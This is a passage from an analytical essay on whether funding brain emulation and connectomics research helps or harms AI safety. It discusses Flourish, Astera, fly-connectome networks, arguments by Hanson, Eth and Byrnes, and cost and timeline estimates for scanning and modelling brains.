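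Even 0.8 days isn't negligible, because the benefit of a $100 million grant would also be small. At the values used in the earlier example, losing 0.8 days of preparation cancels the benefit if the grant raises emulation's chance of coming first by about a hundredth of a percentage point, and a grant could easily raise it by less. The estimate also covers only the harm from an earlier arrival, not the possibility that brain-inspired AI would overtake a safer kind.

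The essay accounts separately for a single large breakthrough, since present methods may stall and neuroscience may be the first to find the missing insight. It supposes a 20 percent chance per decade of a discovery that moves AI forward by five years. The expected gain is one year per decade, or 10 percent, which equals the high value for neuroscience's share.

The assumption about spending matters even more here. At $1.5 billion a year, $100 million is 1/150 of a decade's spending on relevant neuroscience. If the chance of a breakthrough rises in proportion, it goes from 20 percent to about 20.13 percent, and AI arrives about two and a half days sooner on average. If a well-aimed project raised the chance to 22 percent, AI would arrive 36 days sooner on average. Nearly all of that average comes from a small chance that AI arrives five years sooner, which would be a disaster for anyone relying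 on those years to prepare.

The net-harm critic has a different reply to the historical record, arguing that neuroscience has contributed little to AI because it has not yet advanced far enough to offer much. On this view, a project that came close to emulating a human brain would have much more to offer, whatever neuroscience contributed in the past.

Neuroscience has advanced a lot since 1989, though. Researchers can now record from many thousands of neurons at once and have mapped every connection in a fly's brain. If neuroscience had become steadily more useful to AI as it advanced, the list of innovations should show more influence from it in recent years, but it shows less. The critic's reply still works if the usefulness comes suddenly, once somebody has a complete account of how the cortex learns. We can't rule that out from history, since nobody has had such an account, but the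 record does suggest that research well short of that point is less dangerous than the critic fears.

### Flourish and Astera Neuro

Two well-funded groups are now betting that studying the brain can still improve AI. The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* makes the usual argument for this, that brains need far less data and energy than today's AI and are more flexible.

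Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist, and Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, founded the startup Flourish in 2025. Reardon had earlier led Microsoft's Internet Explorer team and co-founded CTRL-Labs, which made devices that read nerve signals. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in June that Flourish had raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion. About a fifth of the money came from Jeff Bezos, and the other investors included Alphabet's venture arm GV and Lux Capital. Flourish says that a server-grade graphics chip uses about 30 times as much energy as a human brain, and it hopes to cut AI's power use by more than a factor of ten.

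Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish* (2026) describes Flourish's method as reverse-engineering real neurons. The net-harm critic quotes one of the company's neuroscientists as wanting to collect data at several scales to find the brain's "core algorithm". According to i-SCOOP, Flourish has built a prototype that learns continuously and is developing a memory mechanism modeled on the hippocampus, so that a model could keep learning without expensive retraining. The prototype would be evidence that the brain's method is better only if it beat ordinary training at the same cost, and did so because of something Flourish had found in a brain.

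Astera Neuro belongs to the Astera Institute, a private research organization whose co-founder Jed McCaleb made his fortune in cryptocurrency. Astera (2025) promised more than $600 million over a decade, rather than the $500 million some accounts give, when it hired Doris Tsao, a neuroscientist known for working out how the brain represents faces. Two months later, in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, McCaleb (2026) put the combined commitment to neuroscience and AGI at over $1 billion for the coming decade. George came from Google DeepMind.

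Tsao's working hypothesis is that the brain builds its picture of the world from basic units, as a language builds sentences from words. Her team plans to record from large numbers of neurons during many kinds of experience, identify the units and the rules for combining them, and then write patterns into the brain to see whether they produce the predicted perceptions. George's team is meant to use her findings to build AI systems, and to send back new questions. Astera's *Neuro* describes this program in detail but reports no results.

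McCaleb lists long-range planning and continual learning among the things current AI does badly. Planning is improving quickly without help from neuroscience, so continual learning looks like the area where neuroscience could help more, and Flourish has chosen it too. This supports one premise of the net-harm argument, because people want to use the brain's learning rules in AI, and those rules are also among the things an emulation most needs.

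Astera intends to publish its data, code and methods as it goes, and would be glad for others to use them. McCaleb argues that keeping insights secret would not help progress toward AGI. He also expects systems built on the brain's principles to be more naturally aligned with how people think. But using the brain's mechanisms would not by itself give a machine human motives.

The two groups also change what an emulation project would add. If Flourish spends its money over five years and Astera spreads its billion over ten, together they will spend about $200 million a year looking for much the same things. Without an emulation project, one of them might make the same discoveries only a little later. But they would also be ready to use an emulation project's results within months, whereas a university laboratory might take years.

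### Networks wired like a fly

Recent experiments test more directly whether brain data improves AI. Most use the fruit fly, because researchers have complete maps of its brain. In *Biological Processing Units*, Yu, Qin and colleagues (2025) turned the connectome of a fly larva into an artificial network of about 3,000 neurons and 65,000 connections. They left the connections unchanged and trained only the parts that feed in data and read out answers.

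The network recognized 98 percent of handwritten digits in a standard test and 58 percent of small color photographs sorted into ten classes, which was better than conventional networks of the same size. The best conventional networks get more than 99 percent on both tests. Even a random network of a few thousand units, with only its output layer trained, recognizes roughly 97 percent of the digits, so most of the score on digits is little evidence that the fly larva's wiring helps.

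A chess version did better. After training on 10,000 games, it chose the right move about 60 percent of the time, nearly ten times as often as transformers. However, it also used a second network that represented the board as a graph, which may account for much of the improvement. Several members of the team are affiliated with a company, Pomegranate Intelligence, and they want to move on to larger connectomes.

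Three papers from October 2026 continue this line of work. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* extends it from the larva to a whole fly connectome, and from pictures to tasks that psychologists devised for people. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* argues that the wiring of the fly's visual system is enough by itself for efficient vision. *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* is the closest to practical engineering. It takes a reusable core from the fly's visual circuits, attaches different inputs and outputs, and tests the result on images that include handwritten digits, medical scans, and ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs.

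Large networks with almost any wiring can learn a great deal, so a network wired like a brain learning a task is weak evidence that the wiring helps. A more informative test compares it with a network that has the same number of neurons and connections but scrambled wiring, trained in the same way. Only the difference in performance between the two is due to the brain's wiring.

Physiology has led to at least one clear gain of this kind. In 2020 Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues replaced the front end of several image-recognition networks with a fixed model of the primate visual cortex, based on published recordings. On a combined test with distorted and deliberately misleading images, the new networks beat the originals by 18 percent and the best existing defenses by 3 percent. The improvement was narrow, and builders of large AI systems did not adopt the method.

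The fly experiments use the fly brain's wiring but rely on standard methods for most of the learning. They therefore don't test the main fear of critics who think promoting emulation does net harm, which is that somebody will copy how a mammal's cortex learns.

### Right about the order, for another reason

The critics of 2007 predicted that some other kind of machine intelligence would come before emulation, and the success of language models has made that look very likely. They also expected brain research to be a major reason, but so far it has not been. Developers got this far with text, faster chips and backpropagation, and would have done so even if nobody had ever mapped a fly's brain. They relied on testing designs by experiment much more than on copying biology.

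If de novo AI is far ahead, promoting emulation probably can't make either emulation or brain-inspired AI arrive first. That weakens both the case for promoting emulation and the case for fearing it. A funder would be more at risk of wasting money than of making the world less safe.

The danger would return if de novo AI stalled on something that brains do well, such as learning continuously from a few examples. The first strong evidence of this danger would be a plasticity rule taken from mouse cortex that beat standard training with the same amount of compute. Flourish and Astera are both spending heavily to find something similar.

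## Are some parts of emulation research safer to advance than others?

Some kinds of emulation research are much more likely than others to discover the brain's learning rules. A laboratory that studies how synapses change may be looking only for these rules, while one that builds faster microscopes isn't looking for them. A funder might therefore avoid much of the danger by choosing carefully which research to fund. Salamon asked whether progress in hardware, imaging or computational neuroscience would do more to speed up emulation or brain-like AI, and people who have tried to answer her have made nearly opposite recommendations.

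### Who already pays for chips, microscopes and neuron models

| Input | What emulation gets | What brain-inspired AI gets | Who pays anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | Enough memory and speed to run a whole brain in detail | Larger models and more experiments | AI companies, chipmakers, defense agencies |
| Brain imaging | A map of one person's neurons and synapses | Wiring patterns to copy, and data for testing ideas | Science agencies, a few nonprofits, Flourish |
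| Computational neuroscience | The neuron models and plasticity rules that make the map run | The learning rules themselves | Science agencies, Flourish, Astera |

AI companies spend so much on hardware that a supporter of emulation could add almost nothing. It is also unclear whether more hardware would be good. Eth points out that abundant computing favors emulation over brain-inspired AI, because an emulation needs more computing to include details that an engineer would leave out. But abundant computing could also let the first AGI, of whatever kind, run in very many copies or at very high speed, and it lets developers find an AGI by brute-force search without understanding how it works.

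Funding makes more of a difference in imaging. Marblestone and Payne argue in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* that private firms won't pay for an openly published connectome, because no single firm could capture most of the benefit. A firm may still pay to scan the parts it wants and keep the results. According to RBC-Ukraine's *ChatGPT може стати застарілим*, which summarizes a report in Wired, Flourish is buying electron microscopes to study cortical columns, the small repeating units of the cortex, and hopes to transfer the principles it finds to silicon. So research on the cortex already has a rich funder, but research on other parts of the brain may not.

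Computational neuroscience, the likely bottleneck for emulation, is also the input with the most to offer AI developers.

### Scans first, neuron models last

One writer on emulation concluded from this that supporters should work on scanning and leave neuron models alone, because of the two, only the models look useful for brain-inspired AI. The reasoning is that evolution fitted the brain's wiring to the way real neurons behave, so engineers who copied the wiring but used their own, much simpler neurons might do no better than with a design they had invented themselves.

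A commenter objected that laboratories will spend decades scanning insects, then pieces of cortex, then monkeys before they scan a complete human brain, and will want to use such expensive data in the meantime. For instance, they could train an artificial network to imitate the brain's patterns of connection and activity, which might give it a head start over a network that begins from random numbers. The writer conceded that he hadn't considered this.

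The objection is stronger for recordings of living brains than for scans of dead ones. Researchers have already used recorded brain activity to reconstruct pictures people were looking at, but preserved tissue has no activity to record. The proposal is safer if "scanning" means only mapping the structure of preserved brains.

It may also be impossible to advance scanning for long without advancing the models. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, notes that good scanning methods would probably speed up neuroscience in general. Jain and Lichtman (2026) expect AI to drive much of the further progress in mapping brains and to help build predictive models of the mapped circuits. If they are right, neuron models could follow the scans fairly quickly, regardless of who funds the models.

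### Hanson's case for early neuron models

Hanson would hate for neuron models to be the last part of emulation research to be finished. He wrote *Bad Emulation Advance* (Hanson, 2009) after IBM announced a simulation with a billion neurons and ten trillion synapses, more than a cat's brain has. The simulation took 500 seconds to reproduce five seconds of activity. DARPA, the US military's research agency, was also spending at least $40 million on a chip that would imitate a mammal's brain. Hanson thought this news was important but bad.

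Emulations can't arrive until all three inputs are ready, so the last one determines how they arrive. Hanson would prefer it to be computing. Computers improve steadily and many companies make them, so the first emulations would be expensive and would take over jobs slowly as their costs fell. If scanning came last, a surprise investment could bring emulations suddenly, and copies of the first few people scanned might fill most jobs before anyone scanned the hundredth. Neuron models would be the worst input to have last, because a sudden insight could produce emulations with almost no warning. That might leave economic and military power very unequal, both among the competing teams and between emulations and the people whose jobs they took. Hanson called DARPA's chip "exactly the wrong research" because it would make computing less likely to come last.

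Sandberg's model supports this argument's claim about suddenness. He generated 100,000 scenarios, randomly varying how much detail an emulation needs, how much a project can spend on computing ($1 million to $1 billion), and how quickly each input improves. Hardware came last in 56 percent of them, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. When he used different historical data on the price of computing, hardware came last in 32 percent, neuroscience in 51 percent and scanning in 17 percent, so these percentages are a poor guide to which input will be last.

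In scenarios where hardware was the last technology to arrive, a million dollars bought one emulation at most. When neuroscience or scanning came last, computers had kept improving in the meantime, and a million dollars could buy many emulations. The number was often below a thousand, but it sometimes reached billions, and in the most extreme scenarios 10¹⁶ or more. Sandberg adds that a breakthrough in neuroscience might come after society had stopped watching the field because it seemed to be making no progress.

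Hanson's argument has become more urgent since 2009. If someone finished accurate neuron models and a human scan tomorrow, each emulation would cost tens of thousands of dollars an hour to run, so the world could adjust gradually. But AI companies will keep making computing cheaper whatever happens in neuroscience, so the longer the neuron models take, the more abruptly emulations will arrive.

Hanson leaves out brain-inspired AI. A commenter on his post asked why anyone with such a detailed model of the brain would need to scan a person, since they could run the model as a baby and let it learn. That would be a generic brain without any particular person's character or memories. Hanson's favorite order, in which computing power arrives last, also gives such machines the longest head start. If neuron models and scans are ready but computers are too weak for a full emulation, a stripped-down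 brain that needs less computing will run first, perhaps years earlier.

If the neuron models come last, complete scans and cheap computers will be waiting for them, and an emulation could follow almost at once. The suddenness that worries Hanson is therefore also what would give emulation a chance of beating brain-inspired AI. In the earlier calculation, promoting emulation broke even at two points of brain-inspired AI per point of emulation, assuming a 50 percent chance of a good future if emulation came first. If a sudden arrival cut that chance to 40 percent, the break-even ratio would fall to

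(0.4 − 0.3) / (0.3 − 0.2) = 1

Prioritizing scanning would then have to at least halve the amount of brain-inspired AI per point of emulation to make up for the suddenness. That priority makes more sense for someone who expects neuron models to contribute to AI, and Hanson's position makes more sense for someone who expects emulation to arrive first anyway.

### A donation to a worm

The discussion *OpenWorm and differential technological development* began in May 2014 with a question from a man who had pledged $250 to OpenWorm, an open project to simulate a small worm cell by cell. He asked whether Hanson's argument justified pledging much more, but then remembered the worry about brain-inspired AI and became unsure whether he should have given anything.

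OpenWorm's coordinator replied that better cell models would help medicine and that the project published all its work. He argued that someone would probably do the research eventually, and that if the public didn't pay for it, a private owner might keep the results. Another participant argued, much like Hanson, that the sooner cell simulation advances, the weaker the computers it will first run on. A third was nervous about spillover and thought the question was so hard that donors should look for causes whose benefits more clearly outweighed their risks.

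Publishing everything helps with Hanson's worry about unequal power but not with the worry about spillover, because AI developers can read the results too. In this case the spillover was probably small, because a worm has no cortex, so a model of its cells would reveal little about the kind of learning that AI developers want to copy. The danger of a neuron model depends a great deal on whose neurons it describes and what they do.

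### Probes inside living brains

Eth (2017) recommends nanoscale neural probes, which neither Hanson nor the scanning-first proposal mentions. These devices would be small enough to record what happens inside and between very large numbers of living brain cells at once. Nobody had built them when Eth wrote.

Eth doubts that anyone can emulate a brain without such probes. Electron microscopes can't record activity. Magnetic resonance imaging works on living people but is far too coarse. An electrode attached to a single cell gives excellent data, but only about a few neurons and a few kinds of signal. The brain uses around ten common neurotransmitters and 200 less common signaling chemicals, and neurons influence one another through electric fields and drifting chemicals as well as through synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom hoped to fill this gap with experiments on tissue in a dish, but Eth thinks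 neurons may behave quite differently there.

Brain-inspired AI doesn't need most of this detail, because its builders can work from some general principles and invent substitutes for whatever they don't understand. Eth therefore thinks probes would help emulation more than they would help brain-inspired AI, and that letting neuroscience get far ahead of them would be dangerous. He would speed up work on probes rather than try to slow neuroscience. Few people work on probes, so each newcomer makes a larger difference. A campaign against neuroscience would cause a backlash and might drive out only its most careful researchers.

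He admits that probes would also help brain-inspired AI gain on de novo AI, but argues that this matters less. Emulation and brain-inspired AI have so much in common that they should arrive close together, so a small speedup can change which comes first. In the invented dates below, probes bring emulation forward by four years and brain-inspired AI by two, so emulation gains two years on brain-inspired AI, which gains two years on de novo AI.

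| De novo AI | Brain-inspired AI | Emulation | First without probes | First with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2080 | 2060, moved to 2058 | 2061, moved to 2057 | Brain-inspired AI | Emulation |
| 2030 | 2060, moved to 2058 | 2061, moved to 2057 | De novo AI | De novo AI |
| 2059 | 2060, moved to 2058 | 2063, moved to 2059 | De novo AI | Brain-inspired AI |

Eth thinks the top row is more likely than the bottom one. That may be right, but the middle row now looks more likely than either, and in that case the probes don't affect which technology comes first.

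The bigger problem is the data that probes would record. A device that sits beside a living synapse for days could show how the synapse changes as the animal learns, which no scan of a dead brain can do. Eth himself says that probes would greatly benefit the neuroscience on which brain-inspired AI depends. Probes would add little danger if AI developers could find the cortex's learning rules without them, but they may be the most dangerous of the tools discussed here if the lack of such data now holds those developers back. A project could limit the risk by using probes only in parts of the brain that do little general learning.

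### Mapping what people want instead of how they learn

*Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (Byrnes, 2023) makes the most detailed case for a safe kind of emulation research. Byrnes favors connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons, because of what it would reveal about different parts of the brain.

In Byrnes's theory, the cortex and a few other regions run large learning algorithms. The hypothalamus and brainstem mostly do other work, including running the circuits for innate drives, which make pain unpleasant and food attractive to a hungry animal. He believes some of these circuits also produce human social instincts, and through them friendship and morality. Roughly, the drives determine what a person wants and the learning regions work out how to get it.

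Byrnes hopes that scientists will understand the brain's drives well before they understand how it learns. If they understood learning first, people would have algorithms capable of AGI and might want to make a machine compassionate, but they wouldn't know how. Unfortunately, neuroscience seems to be heading that way. Byrnes says nearly all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms study the brain's learning regions. They ask how a reward changes what an animal has learned, but rarely how the brain calculates the reward.

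A connectome would help us understand the drives much more than the cortex's learning algorithm. The wiring of the cortex is largely a product of learning, so a map of it resembles the weights of a trained AI model, which give only indirect evidence about the program that trained them. Scientists have also studied the cortex intensively for decades. They already have a map of a cubic millimeter of mouse visual cortex that includes more than 500 million synapses and the recorded activity of over 70,000 neurons. If the cortex is as uniform as Byrnes thinks, mapping more of it will mostly produce similar data.

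By contrast, Byrnes describes the hypothalamus and brainstem as a few thousand groups of neurons, each with its own job, such as keeping track of loneliness. Graduate students in a handful of laboratories carefully characterize about ten groups a year. At that rate, 2,000 groups would take two centuries. Scientists know the hunger circuits fairly well because obesity research funds the work, but few sponsors have a similar interest in compassion. A connectome would help researchers choose which groups to study first, though it wouldn't explain what the groups do.

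Byrnes also explains why this knowledge should do little to speed up AGI. An AI that learns from reward needs a rule that scores outcomes and a method for finding actions that score well. To build a powerful AI, developers need a very good method, but almost any scoring rule will do. They have little reason to work out a humane rule, so other people have to do that work.

The same circuits matter for emulation. An emulation with an accurate cortex and a faulty hypothalamus might be as clever as the original person but lack her kindness. Researchers who understood the drives could avoid this. Byrnes thinks that if they also had complete human connectomes stored before anyone understood the cortex, emulation could arrive soon after brain-inspired AI or, with great effort and luck, perhaps a year or two before it. According to a later review of his post, an AI might also study an emulation to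 infer what people value.

Marblestone and Payne want the US government to try something like this through a $150 million, five-year project. It would map the brains of five small mammals chosen for their contrasting social lives: a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. Voles form lasting pairs, and naked mole-rats live in cooperative colonies somewhat like those of ants. Researchers could compare the maps to look for the circuits behind such differences. Marblestone and Payne say that a mouse connectome, once expected to cost about a billion dollars, could soon cost around $30 million.

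Their plan is less selective than Byrnes's argument. It covers whole brains, cortex included, and makes all the data public. They also advertise it as a source of wiring templates for brain-like chips and as training for graduate students in "brain-inspired AI engineering". They need votes in Congress, so they naturally promise benefits to everyone, but some of these benefits are the spillover that critics of emulation research want to prevent.

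The alignment benefit is uncertain too. Byrnes himself worries that human social drives may differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees, let alone voles. And a company that knew how to build compassion into a machine might still choose a more profitable drive.

### Would a published mouse connectome help the wrong people?

In 2026 Byrnes debated connectomics with the critic who thinks emulation research does net harm, and they agreed on a good deal. Byrnes also guesses that an emulation project announced without details will do harm. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* allows that connectomics may be an exception, though the critic believes this only "a little bit". The critic's main argument is about projects that get most of the way to an emulation, and a connectome alone doesn't get that far.

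Byrnes and the critic disagree about whether to publish a mouse connectome. The critic thinks publishing it would probably make it significantly easier to build a partial emulation, and that somebody else could then enlarge and train the emulation's cortex. Byrnes answers that the cortex is the hard part of a mouse's intelligence, and that a connectome shows the cortex at a single moment but not how it reached that state. A huge mapping project is unlikely to discover anything about a cortical column that smaller studies missed. At best, the map might reveal what the mouse knew. AI systems are already extremely good at applying existing knowledge, so Byrnes thinks the dangerous knowledge is how a brain works out something new.

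The critic isn't sure this covers every case. Human cortex may differ enough from mouse cortex to suggest new ideas. Someone might also build a crude copy from the wiring and make it capable through ordinary machine learning, without finding the brain's own learning rule. The second possibility is more serious because it gets around Byrnes's main point. But the copy would then have to beat existing AI systems trained by the same methods, and results from networks wired like fly brains give little reason to expect that.

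Part of the dispute is about whether to trust offers to speed up AI slightly in exchange for progress on alignment. The critic distrusts them because people have made such offers before with bad results, and funders couldn't tell the good ones from the bad. He compares the situation to a used-car lot, where there is probably a good deal but the buyer can't identify it. Byrnes shares the suspicion but thinks people should still consider each argument, and that the benefit they require in exchange should be "high but not infinite". As a rough illustration, the critic wouldn't shorten a 30-year pause by two years to raise the chance of solving alignment by a tenth of a percentage point. Few people would, but Byrnes expects connectomics to take away much less time than that and to teach much more.

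A project could resolve most of the disagreement by publishing its maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem and withholding its map of the cortex. If Byrnes is right that the drives are in the hypothalamus and brainstem, alignment researchers would lose little, though the published maps would lack some of the connections to the cortex. Emulation researchers would have to wait for the cortex map.

Byrnes would be wrong about the risk if somebody used a scan of the cortex to find a learning rule that improved AI. Flourish's work may test this. If its first real advances come from its electron microscopes rather than from older papers or recordings of living animals, scanning the cortex is more dangerous than he thinks. He would be wrong about the benefit if researchers had a complete map of the mouse hypothalamus for years and still couldn't work out what makes a mouse seek company, or if they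 did work it out but an AI trained with a similar reward was no kinder than others.

The critic's worry about connectomics would look mistaken if a whole mouse connectome had been public for several years and well-funded companies had searched it for ideas without building a better learning system from the cortex. The public map of a cubic millimeter of mouse cortex is already a small version of this test. No widely used AI method has come from it so far, which slightly favors Byrnes, but few AI developers have tried very hard to find one.

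## Could a human emulation arrive before artificial general intelligence?

Byrnes's maps of the brain's drives might help with alignment even if nobody ever ran an emulation. Most other safety arguments for promoting emulation depend on it arriving before AGI, or soon enough afterward to matter. Bostrom thought extra effort could change the order only if the two technologies were close to arriving at the same time. In late 2026 they don't look close, and much of the remaining work on emulation is slow laboratory work that money can only partly speed up.

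### From a worm to a person

In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed progress toward brain emulation in five species. Researchers have made the most progress in mapping how neurons connect, and less in recording what neurons do. No model of any species has all the features an emulation needs.

| | Neurons | Mapped | Recorded at once | Modeled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | About ten complete connectomes | About half the neurons | Zigzag crawling, with 136 neurons |
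| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading unfinished | About 80 percent, roughly once a second | A circuit of 3,000 neurons that controls the eyes |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Complete brain and nerve cord | Whole brain, but without separating most neurons | Feeding and grooming, with the whole brain's wiring |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimeter of cortex | One million neurons | 50,000 neurons of visual cortex |
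| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimeter of cortex | Tiny regions, in patients | 86 billion simplified neurons with guessed wiring |

The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a map, published in *Nature* in June 2026, of how the fly's central nervous system interacts with the rest of its body. The map suggests that many local circuits share control of behavior, so a model of the brain alone may leave out much of what controls the fly's behavior.

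Nobody has recorded individual spikes, the brief electrical pulses most neurons use to signal, from more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. The zebrafish larva comes closest because it is transparent. Researchers give its neurons a protein that glows when they are active, and can image more than 70,000 of them about once a second. But some of its neurons fire in bursts of 40 or 50 spikes a second, so this method misses most of those spikes. A newer method tracks voltage directly and takes more than 200 images a second, but it has covered only a quarter to a third of the brain, in one fish.

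Without such recordings, modelers have to guess many of a model's settings from the wiring, and experiments on worms show that these guesses can be unreliable. One team activated single neurons in the worm's head and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often didn't follow the wiring diagram, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. Even two worms of the same sex and age can differ in 40 to 50 percent of their synaptic connections, so combining data from several worms doesn't produce an accurate model of any one of them.

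Recordings alone have had limited success too. Another team trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the best network could predict a worm's neural activity about 14 seconds (20 steps) ahead. The team estimated, from how the errors shrank as data grew, that predicting about two minutes (180 steps) ahead would take recordings from some 8,400 worms.

Skeptics often point out that the worm's wiring has been public since 1986 and nobody has emulated a worm yet. Schons replies that worms are unusually hard to record. A crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and its body twists into shapes that no tracking software can follow. This explains the slow progress on worms but isn't very encouraging about people, because a human brain is opaque and microscopes can see only about a millimeter into living tissue. Schons expects whole-brain recording to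 remain infeasible in mammals for now, so modelers would have to infer neurons' activity from their structure and molecules. He calls this approach speculative and surprisingly neglected.

The largest simulation of a human brain has 86 billion neurons, but it is limited in other ways. Its builders, at Fudan University in China, estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one team member's brain, and the scan was far too coarse to show individual cells. They gave each neuron only about 600 synapses on average and simulated about five minutes of brain activity.

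### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fruit fly that followed taste cues toward some banana, stopped to clean dust off its antennae, and ate. The company announced it had "uploaded" a fly brain. Its technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes the fly more modestly as a combination of models that other researchers had already published.

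The brain's wiring came from a real fly and includes about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Researchers used software to infer which neurotransmitter each neuron uses, and therefore whether it excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to. Every neuron follows the same simple rule, adding up its inputs, gradually losing charge, and firing when the total passes a threshold. The virtual body has 87 joints and is based on an X-ray scan of a fly.

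The leg movements came from existing controllers, not from the connectome. The controllers' developers had trained them to imitate walking flies, and Eon modified them slightly. The brain model steers these controllers through a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body. For example, activity in two types of neuron makes the virtual fly turn, and activity in another makes it walk forward. Eon's team chose by hand how strongly each signal should affect the movement. They included a model of the visual system, but they call its activity somewhat "decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does. Learning, hunger and hormones are largely missing.

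Eon Systems compares this arrangement to predicting where a car will go from its steering wheel and pedals, without simulating the engine. This is a sensible way to study the brain, but the fly's realistic gait is no evidence that the brain model is accurate, because the controllers would produce a convincing walk whatever brain model was steering them.

Bing Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, made the same point with an experiment two weeks later. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that her team connected a simulated worm brain to a virtual fly body and trained an artificial network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the fly walked. Srinivas Turaga, who models fly brains at the Janelia Research Campus, said that any random network connected this way might produce a walking fly, and that Eon had not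 published enough detail to show that its model was better than a random one. Another scientist publicly called Eon's "fly upload" video misleading. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and one of Zanichelli's co-authors, conceded that the fly was not "a full blown copy" and said he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

The Transmitter says that Eon joined the parts together using deep reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, but Eon describes imitation training and connections set by hand. If Eon is right, Brunton's experiment isn't an exact parallel, though in both cases a trained component outside the brain produces the walking.

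The evidence for the brain model itself is better. Before the model had a body, researchers fed it simulated sugar signals. According to Schons, the resulting activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, although most of the virtual brain was silent. To find out how much the wiring contributes, Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggests comparing the model with a randomly wired version, a test that other fly networks also need. Eon could check whether a simulated fly with a scrambled connectome still stops to groom when it gets dusty.

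Even if the fly passed, a human emulation would not be much nearer, because Eon left out learning.

### Scanning 86 billion neurons

A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses in a volume of 1,200 cubic centimeters. The essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates what it would take to image all of it finely enough to see every synapse. Twenty of the fastest electron microscopes would need about four years for a mouse brain, or 80 microscope-years. A human brain is 2,400 times larger:

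80 × 2,400 = 192,000 microscope-years

At current prices that would cost around $100 billion.

Expansion microscopy is slower now but could become much cheaper. The best current version images a thousandth of a cubic millimeter in six and a half hours, so a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years. Other light microscopes are 56 times faster but can't yet resolve synapses well enough. An instrument that combined the faster optics with the best tissue preparation would cut the total to about 16,000 microscope-years and the cost to perhaps $4 billion, but none exists yet.

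Expansion microscopy also lets researchers label four to six kinds of protein at a time, and more if they repeat the staining and imaging. The process destroys the brain, so they would have to decide in advance which proteins matter, and would need another brain if they later found they had missed an important one.

Proofreading, or checking the traced neurons, has usually cost far more than imaging them. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that a mouse connectome would cost $200 million to $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for human proofreading. Google has since released PATHFINDER, software that reduces the proofreading about 80-fold, which would bring its cost down to between $90 million and $260 million. Schons now thinks a complete mouse connectome might take about five years and cost $100 million, though elsewhere in the same article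 he puts the cost in the low hundreds of millions.

PATHFINDER's 80-fold reduction isn't nearly enough for a human brain. Experts spent more than 3.5 hours per neuron correcting the software's mistakes in the cubic millimeter of human cortex. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours, or 150 million working years, and an 80-fold reduction would still leave nearly two million working years. Whole neurons would probably take even longer, because many of the fibers in such a small sample extend beyond its edges. Schons says a complete mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more.

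Proofreading the map of a human brain therefore has to become almost entirely automatic, which many specialists expect fairly soon. The total cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on small animals. It would have to fall to about one cent for a human connectome to cost $1 billion.

### The rules nobody has measured

Scanning a human brain would be enormously expensive, but researchers know roughly how to do it. Learning the rules of plasticity, which describe how neurons change, may be harder because nobody knows how many measurements it would take. An emulation needs to predict how a neuron will have changed an hour or a day after it receives particular inputs, given its type and state. Researchers can study this by growing neurons in a dish, stimulating them, and preserving them at a chosen moment to examine their molecules.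 Preserving a neuron kills it, so researchers can examine each one at only a single moment.

The 2026 essay estimates that each measurement would cost $30 to $100. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, more than the cheaper kind of scan.

The human brain has somewhere around 100 to 1,000 types of neuron. If there are 1,000, a million measurements provide 1,000 for each type. That is enough to test ten patterns of input in ten chemical environments at ten different times:

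10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000

This might be plenty if each type follows a few simple rules, but it would be far too little if a neuron's response depends on its mixture of neighbors, hormones and recent activity. Nobody has yet tried to work out the full set of rules for even one type of neuron, so there is no earlier case to estimate from. Neurons in a dish may also change differently from neurons in a brain.

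Computer simulations could replace some of these experiments. A recent simulation followed about 1,000 molecules for ten seconds inside a single dendritic spine, the tiny bump on a neuron where it receives a synapse. It took about 2,400 processor-hours and covered only one chain of chemical reactions. The changes that matter for learning last minutes or hours and involve many more molecules. The essay estimates that simulating one of these changes would cost $20,000 to $2 million, even with software rewritten for faster chips. Researchers would need fewer simulations than experiments, because a simulation shows every moment instead of just the last one, but experiments still look cheaper for now.

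The rules are much the same in everyone, so researchers might have to work them out only once, which makes the expense easier to justify.

### The late 2040s or 2027

Schons gives the most careful recent estimate of when emulation might arrive. He thinks researchers could accurately emulate a small brain, such as a fly's or a larval fish's, in three to eight years for around $100 million. If that succeeds, he expects the first convincing mouse model in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and the first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

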